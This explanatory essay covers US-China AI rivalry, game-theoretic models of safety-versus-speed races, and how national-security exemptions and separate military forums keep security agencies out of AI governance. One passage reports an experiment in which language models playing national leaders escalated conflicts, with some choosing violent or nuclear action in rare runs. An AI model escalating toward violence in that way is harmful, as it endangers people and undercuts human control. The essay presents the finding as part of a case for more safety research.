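# Great-power AI rivalry and the place of military and intelligence agencies in AI safety

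## What the rivalry is and who the agencies are

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats its standing against the other as a matter of national security. They compete over AI models, the general-purpose programs behind products such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and over the specialised chips used to train and run them. For this reason, the Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The two countries also compete to put AI to military use. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", its armed forces draw on what its commercial companies develop. The US Department of Defense, known as the Pentagon, started Project Maven in April 2017 to identify people and objects in drone video.

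The rivalry affects AI safety in two ways. First, a government or company that fears coming second has a reason to skip precautions. Second, military and intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge about hostile uses of technology and work mostly in secret, while civilians do most AI safety work, largely in the open. People disagree about whether the agencies should take part in that work.

All of this is happening quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Estimates of American investment in AI for 2026 exceed $700 billion, roughly equal to the Pentagon's entire 2020 budget. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after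 postponement last month* (2026). Losing two months of early access is significant because the industry releases new leading models every few months. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that by December Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that superintelligence would come soon.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. But the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September, requires every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever it would have written "artificial intelligence". The order kept the legal definition of a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. An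 official American document from late 2026 about Super Intelligence may therefore concern software as ordinary as a spam filter. Giella found that usage is uneven even inside the government, with both terms on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered his state's agencies to keep saying AI.

### Whether it is an arms race

Politicians have talked of an AI arms race for years. In late 2019 Andrew Yang, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in a debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019). Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more narrowly, to mean a competition in which rival states build up military power mainly in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. A technology race is a competition to be first with a new capability,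 rather than to have more of an existing weapon.

The American government's own language fits the technology race better. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A later White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and security rewards. This claim is about coming first, and most of it concerns commerce.

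Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that "arms race" is simply the wrong name. Scharre is a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His first point is that AI is not a weapon; it is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. His second point rests on a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. For Wallace, two states are in an arms race when

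- they have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other;
- the military spending of both grows abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year in real terms and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, where 4 to 5 percent is normal;
- the growth comes from the rivalry itself and not from domestic causes.

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the condition that rivals be comparable and interdependent, but he thinks military spending on AI is too low for the case to hold. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion.

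Wallace's test depends on how fast spending grows, which a single year's budget share doesn't show, but the arithmetic still supports Scharre. AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, from $5 billion to $40 billion, to lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10 percent. Chinese spending looked smaller still. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that manages to absorb the technology into its organisation.

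Several years of real growth above 10 percent in both countries' military budgets would change the verdict, if there were also signs that each country was responding to the other's AI programmes. Ordinary growth, or growth that came from domestic politics, would count against changing it.

Military budgets may well be the wrong place to look, though. Companies now pay for most of the development, and a model sold to find faults in customers' software will also find them in a rival state's software. Scharre anticipated a similar argument, writing that counting private investment would raise the total but weaken the claim that the race is about arms, since most of that money does not go into weapons. That reply seems weaker for general-purpose models, which a military can use even if nobody built them as weapons, than for, say, self-driving cars.

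Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) disagree in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calling arms race dynamics "already observable". They cite conduct rather than budgets, noting that battlefield-tested AI is spreading from smaller wars and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging know-how. They use "arms race" more loosely than Wallace does, and their observations are compatible with Scharre's arithmetic.

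Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, as the political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out, because it can also deter an attack. The danger lies in how the rival responds. With AI, Scharre worries that commanders will hand more decisions to machines because the other side's machines decide faster, until people no longer control the pace of the fighting. This kind of dilemma can arise without abnormal spending. It depends on what each side believes about the other, so talk of a race can make it worse. Writing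 in Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre had already identified the main danger as a perceived race that prompts everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

### The agencies and the companies

The security agencies are the military and intelligence agencies, including the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The largest in the United States is the Pentagon, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. It buys AI from companies and uses it to analyse images, plan operations and find targets.

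The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, so it has reasons both to exploit weaknesses in software and to fix them. It uses AI to sift and translate what it collects. Since 2023 it has run a centre that advises companies on protecting their AI systems from theft and tampering.

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the Department of Energy. Their scientists keep the country's warheads working without explosive tests, largely by running simulations on some of the world's fastest computers, and they know which information would help someone build a bomb. They are also getting more AI work. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department is to use its national laboratories' supercomputers and data to build an AI platform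 for research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Those laboratories include the three weapons laboratories, but most of the others do civilian science.

The director of national intelligence, currently Jay Clayton, coordinates the American intelligence agencies. In October 2026, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force on AI, jointly with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian agency that polices business practices (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

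Britain's GCHQ does much the same work as the NSA and shares intelligence with it. GCHQ uses AI to search large volumes of data. Its public-facing branch, the National Cyber Security Centre, publishes advice on securing AI systems.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is formally the armed force of the Communist Party. It is adding AI to its drones, surveillance and command systems. Georgetown researchers found that most of its AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The Ministry of State Security handles both espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home. Western governments blame it for many hacking campaigns, but outsiders know very little about how it uses AI.

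Companies, rather than any of these agencies, build the leading frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. By contrast, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons with government money and in secret from the start. An American agency that wants to know what a new AI model can do has to buy the model or ask the company for it, unless Congress gives the agency the power to demand it.

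So far the American government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to. In the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed the country's lead to its AI industry and to his refusal to burden that industry with regulation. The 30 days of early access depend on the companies' consent. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The June order is firmer with the government's own departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists, among other tasks, two due by 2 July, a month after the signing: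 prioritizing the cybersecurity of national security systems and prioritizing that of the Pentagon's systems.

### Four meanings of taking part

A civilian AI safety effort is public or private work, not run by a security agency, to find and reduce the dangers of AI. These dangers include models that help people make weapons or break into computers, failures in systems that others rely on, and a loss of human control over very capable AI. Those doing this work include government testing institutes, AI companies' safety teams, university researchers, and the scientists and diplomats behind international reports and summits on AI.

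Someone who proposes that security agencies take part in AI safety may mean any of four things. These differ so much in what an agency would have to do that a person can sensibly favour one and oppose another.

- An agency can supply classified knowledge of threats. If it knows which step in making a nerve agent defeats most amateurs, it can tell civilian testers to check whether a model helps with that step. The agency gives information away and need not see the model. The testers get a better test, though they may be unable to explain in public why they chose it.

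- An agency can test models itself. Its staff then carry out the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with their own tools and behind their own walls. Now information flows toward the agency, and the same finding can serve defence or attack. An agency that learns that a model is good at breaking into foreign networks may want the ability for itself.

- An agency can accept the same rules as civilian users. Here it is a user of AI that gives up some freedom of action, and it contributes no expertise at all. Laws on AI often contain a national-security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence uses out of their scope, and taking part in this sense means narrowing that clause or doing without it.

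- An agency can help verify agreements. Verification is the means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others keep it, and intelligence agencies have long done such checking from outside with satellites, sensors and other tools of their own, which diplomats call national technical means. The job presupposes an agreement, so for AI it depends on diplomacy such as the American and Chinese talks of 2026. It also presupposes something to observe. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, much as it can photograph a missile silo, but the picture will not show what model the computers inside are training.

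## How rivalry trades safety for speed: a model and an experiment

Donald Trump's reluctance to add safeguards to AI for fear of losing the lead is an example of how rivalry can lead a government to trade safety for speed. How many precautions a government skips out of this fear depends on how much advantage a small lead gives, how much the government minds losing, and what it knows about its rival. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models to find out when the fear makes a race dangerous and what would ease it. For security agencies, these models are mostly relevant to verification, because much of what one great power knows about another's secret projects comes from its own intelligence services.

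The model that fits rival states best comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology. Each begins with a capability x, which stands for the wealth and skill it brings to the race and which it can't change once the race is on. Each then chooses a level of safety s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety costs speed one for one, so a state's performance is

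k = x − s

The better performer doesn't always win, because research involves luck. State 1 wins with probability

P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

and state 2 wins otherwise. The number m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever either state does. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 69 percent chance of winning at m = 4 and an 88 percent chance at m = 10.

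The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s, the winner's own safety level, it works. Otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − n, where n is enmity, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. At n = 1 a state finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster, and near 0 it hardly minds who wins. State 1's expected payoff is therefore

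s₁P₁ + (1 − n)s₂P₂

Suppose state 1 gives up a sliver of safety. If it was going to win anyway, it has made disaster more likely, which costs it P₁ for each unit of safety given up. In return its chance of winning rises by mP₁P₂ per unit, and each bit of that chance is worth s₁ − (1 − n)s₂, the difference between a victory of its own and one by its rival. At the best choice the cost equals the gain. Dividing both by P₁ leaves

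1 = mP₂[s₁ − (1 − n)s₂]

The same equation holds for state 2 with the numbers swapped. If the equation gives a safety level above 1, which is complete safety, the state chooses 1.

### A worked example

If two states have equal capability and both know it, they choose the same s and each wins half the time. The equation then becomes 1 = m × ½ × ns, so s = 2/(nm), capped at 1.

When enmity is at its maximum (n = 1), both states are completely safe at m = 2, and disaster never happens. At m = 4 both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. At m = 10 they choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Cutting corners doesn't make either state more likely to win, since each still wins half the time, as it would if both had been careful. At m = 10 each state's expected payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.5 if both had been completely safe.

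Lowering enmity to n = 0.5 makes equal rivals completely safe at m = 4 and cuts the chance of disaster at m = 10 from 80 to 60 percent.

If one state has a capability lead of about 0.69, with m = 4 and enmity back at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.83 and the laggard about 0.36. (These levels satisfy the equation, since 4 × 0.3 × 0.83 and 4 × 0.7 × 0.36 are both about 1.) The gap in safety reduces the leader's performance advantage to 0.69 − 0.47, or roughly 0.21, which is enough to win 70 percent of the time. The probability of disaster is 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 31 percent, compared with 50 percent when the two states are equally capable.

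The same calculation for other values of m, still with n = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness m | Equal rivals | Capability gap of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 44% |

A gap makes the race safer in the two lower rows, but only because the leader takes fewer risks and usually wins. The laggard at m = 4 takes more risks than either side does when they are equal. In the top row, the leader is already as safe as it can be, so the gap only makes the laggard take more risks, and the race becomes more dangerous.

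When enmity is lower, a lead for one side can make both sides choose more safety. With n = 0.5 and m = 10, equal rivals each choose a safety level of 0.4. If one has a lead of about 0.39, the leader chooses 0.75 and the laggard 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent. The laggard has less reason to take risks for a small chance of winning if it finds its rival's victory tolerable.

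### When openness lowers the risk

In these examples, each state knows its own capability and its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solved the model for states that know only their own capability and for states that know neither, averaging the risk over many possible pairs of rivals. States that know neither are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. They mostly avoid cutting corners because they can't tell whether it would help them.

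Whether a state is better off knowing both its own strength and its rival's depends on decisiveness. Learning each other's strength calms most unequal rivals but alarms equal ones. In the main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about m = 6 and more dangerous above that.

The switch happens because the danger comes from weak states under secrecy and from closely matched states under openness. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is strong expects to be ahead and stays careful, while a weak one assumes it is behind and cuts corners. When m is very high, a weak state can win only if its rival is even weaker, which is rare. Openness is dangerous when two states are close in strength, whatever their level, and that happens more often.

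As m falls, rivals who know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety raises their chance of winning by much less. Weak states racing in secret change their behaviour more slowly and win more often by luck, so below some value of m they become the bigger problem.

The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. Believing it was behind, the United States built fast. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Here a security agency's bad estimate of a rival made the race worse, and credible Soviet disclosure might have slowed it. But the Soviet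 launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the race by showing publicly that the Soviet Union was at least level with the United States. The Americans hurried their own delayed satellite into orbit four months later.

These cases fit the model loosely. The model is about the risk that a new technology goes wrong when the winner uses it, whereas the missile race mostly produced more missiles. The Americans also kept building long after they learned in 1961 that they were ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a known lead lets the leader relax.

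Decisiveness is difficult to measure, so the authors suggest looking at how certain people are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The authors read this as rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity had risen too, and in the model either change would reduce safety.

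Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned that hype about fast, certain progress could itself cause corner-cutting. If governments now believe, as Meta's chief AI officer does, that superintelligence is close, they will act as though m is high, even if they are wrong about the technology. Between two closely matched states that act this way, openness about capabilities does harm.

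Two extensions of the model increase the risk of disaster. In one, the loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, so each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and takes less care. In the other, one state fears disasters less than its rival, and the more cautious rival reduces its safety efforts to keep up.

### Why an earlier model favoured secrecy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had reached a more pessimistic view of openness. Their model has the same trade-off between capability and safety, but the team with the highest score always wins, which amounts to setting m at infinity. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. But full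 openness can be safer than partial secrecy at low enmity, and where skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same results when they let m grow without limit. They added luck to the race, and with enough of it, openness becomes the safer condition over a wide range. So the disagreement is about whether a slightly better AI programme reliably wins.

More competitors also raise the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the chance of disaster among completely ignorant teams rises from zero with two teams to 60 percent with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

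### When rivals can answer each other

All the calculations so far assume that each side chooses only once. Real governments watch each other for years and adjust, which changes what information is useful for.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it deploys the unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the worked example, equality was usually the dangerous condition, but this result suggests that a very hostile rival may be more dangerous slightly behind than level. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. States that had been holding back from the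 riskiest technologies respond by taking more risk, which can cancel or outweigh the gain in safety.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously set their speed of development, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

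The firms can sustain a safe pace if running ahead is dangerous enough. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, while at intermediate levels either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the leader racing, although both firms would do better if both slowed down.

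Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this middle case. Suppose a firm's rival can't see its new model until the firm deploys it, after a delay L. If the firm races while its rival keeps to the safe pace, it builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can react, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of the maximum speed. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed and the delay is a year, the firm gains half a year of full-speed work. Restraint lasts only if L stays below some limit. The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by hosting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models.

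Between states, that job would fall largely to intelligence agencies, unless the states allowed each other's inspectors in. The model makes the job easier by assuming that both players know exactly where safety research stands. The United States and China have no shared measure of this, so even if an agency promptly detected a rival's new AI system, its government could still misjudge whether the rival had exceeded the safe pace.

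Faster detection doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and a rival learns of it only after a random delay. When detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, since neither can count on the other to notice that it has stopped and follow. But when each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster detection can at first make things worse. Each firm would rather wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped than stop first, and faster detection makes waiting more attractive. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

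The one-shot model is therefore about learning how strong the rival is, which can start a sprint between equals. The dynamic model is about learning whether the rival is keeping to a slower pace. Mutual restraint requires that knowledge, even though it also tempts each side to let the other go first. A spy satellite or an informant may well reveal both, and a government can't choose to learn only the useful one.

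Companies could go further and share the research itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies moving from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outdoes every human scientist. This takes them 18 months if they race. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a published scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size. If every company published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the same pace as under the limit, because none could get ahead. If one company holds back alone, as Anthropic did in late 2026 when it delayed a training run, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost.

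Gan acknowledges that published findings also reach foreign rivals. To a government that wants to lead the world in AI, publishing them looks like giving away an advantage. A narrower bargain may be easier to accept. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

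### An experiment with people

All these results assume players who calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested people in a similar position. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

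A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A setback wiped out the player's earnings, but it could happen only to a player who had won or tied. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people facing a 90 percent maximum would play more safely than those facing 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and scores on a standard test of risk attitudes did not predict people's choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. According to the test statistics and regressions, that group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, though one figure caption says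 the opposite.

The rules of the game may explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59 in all. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that single choice carries only a 10 percent risk, since it is one round in nine, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. Choosing Unsafe once therefore raised a player's expected earnings in every group. But if both players in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe every time, they could expect only about 7 units each.

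The researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in that case. But when the researchers used the type of analysis they had originally registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others in general, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

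There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just played Safe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in the regression that also accounted for each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In the simpler regression, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, if anything. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers had collected the data to test something else.

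Players in the experiment tended to answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, a pattern that resembles the security dilemma. They were strangers with no history of hostility, playing for small sums, which makes it a little more plausible that officials under far greater pressure would do the same. But officials decide in groups, over months, with advisers whose job is to object, and those conditions might weaken or strengthen this tendency.

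The larger gap between the models and the experiment is in who a disaster harms. In the models, a reckless winner harms everyone, which gives rivals a common interest in restraint. In the experiment, each player risked only their own earnings, and a player who lost the race risked nothing. So the experiment can't show whether people hold back to spare others, or whether a shared danger would have led the pairs to cooperate. It also didn't test the effects of secrecy, because every player could see the opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk. And because no one played without a rival, it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much came from Unsafe paying better.

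## Where public AI safety forums leave out military and intelligence work

Security agencies can be missing from AI governance in three ways: they may send nobody to the meetings, the rules may exempt them, or the published evidence may not cover their systems. A common complaint is that AI governance covers everyone except the organisations with the most dangerous uses for the technology. This is right about the rules, whose exemptions are public, and mostly right about the evidence. It is weakest about the meetings, because defence ministers do attend international conferences on AI, though usually not the ones on AI safety. Of the four meanings of taking part, obeying the rules matters most here, followed by supplying knowledge.

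### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so it can reach DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI. Its national-security exemption, in the Act's *Article 2 Scope*, has three parts:

- The Act leaves alone the member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private contractor gets the same exemption as a ministry.
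- It does not apply to a system outside the EU market whose output serves only those purposes inside the EU. An example would be software in the United States that analyses satellite images for a European army.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly to make compliance easier for businesses, and kept the central exemption word for word.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for excluding military and national security uses. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security work, it also cites "operational needs" and the national rules that already apply.

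The argument from national responsibility is weaker than it looks. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou cites a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the national-security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves, without involving private companies. The AI Act's exemption also covers contractors, so a future ruling could narrow it.

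Vogiatzoglou also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it covers. The court's test is whether a threat is severe and present or foreseeable, rather than general and permanent. A company can't know whether a threat will meet that test when it puts a product on the market. Critics fear that governments will use the uncertainty to exempt systems that have little to do with national security, such as those used for border management.

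The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) of the Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states that includes Britain and Ukraine, treats intelligence and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities will respect human rights law and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. This exclusion follows from the organisation's founding statute, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join the convention.

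Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". This is slightly overstated, since a state may still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies. But the clause's understanding about human rights only repeats states' existing obligations, and a state that uses the clause also avoids the treaty's transparency and oversight requirements.

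While governments were still drafting the convention, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023) argued that a blanket exemption was unjustifiable. Human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, provided the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Agencies must therefore justify each restriction, a requirement that a blanket exemption would remove.

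### The UN panel, the safety report and the summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. The Assembly limited both to the non-military domain. Its first major resolution on AI, which the Biden administration introduced in 2024, had the same limit. All 193 member states, including China, supported that resolution, as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The limit matches how the UN divides its work, since its disarmament bodies handle weapons. It probably also made agreement between rivals easier.

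The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with British backing, has no comparable exemption. It covers general-purpose AI, including the help a model might give a hostile state with hacking, but excludes most purpose-built weapons. The larger limit is that it relies on research its writers can cite, which rules out classified tests.

Civilian researchers try to fill this gap. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, but write in a personal capacity. Their 2026 paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describes a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models played the leaders of rival nations. The models could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated the conflict early, sometimes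 suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them took violent or nuclear action in rare runs.

Those were commercial models in an invented world, and outsiders can't tell whether the versions armed forces use, with their own data and instructions, behave the same way. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that current safety methods can't guarantee that frontier models will be reliable in military settings. Armed forces may have evidence that would strengthen or weaken this conclusion, and they could help civilian researchers by sharing it, without accepting any new rules.

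The international AI summits produced no binding rules, so they needed no exemptions for military or intelligence work. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments signed a declaration that covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but not their own military use of AI. The Paris summit in February 2025 was a partial exception, because a group of states signed a separate declaration there on human control of AI-enabled weapons. India organised the New Delhi summit of February 2026 around seven themes, from workers' skills to "safe and trusted AI", none of them military.

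By then the summits were also leaving out much of civilian AI safety. Kraus describes how the Paris summit turned to investment and economic opportunity after the more cautious meetings at Bletchley and Seoul, and how the United States and Britain refused to sign its main statement. Security agencies have had some part in this civilian work, since intelligence staff help some of the government testing institutes that grew up around the summits.

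### The separate military meetings

Governments discuss military AI in separate forums. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second. Security agencies are represented at these summits. Defence ministers attend, and the UN's disarmament research institute also lists international organisations, industry, academics and civil society among the participants (UNIDIR, 2026).

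Support from the great powers has faded, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the 2023 document. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the 2024 document. Neither country endorsed the third, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

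Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. It includes Ukraine, which is at war, and the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan. The declaration is not legally binding, however, so signing it commits them to little.

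Attendees told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. An adviser on the process said others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Although the document is voluntary and covers only military AI, signatories agree to share information on their national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

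It also omits three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. RSIS found the omission of the nuclear agreement unsurprising. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

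The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. This is close to the trade-off in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit in The Hague. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Its provisions include oversight of high-stakes uses by senior officials, rigorous testing, and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also had a provision for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States had removed it by November 2023, when other states began to endorse the declaration. Kraus counts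 the declaration among the Biden-era efforts that faded or lost priority under Trump.

For more than ten years, governments at the UN in Geneva have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

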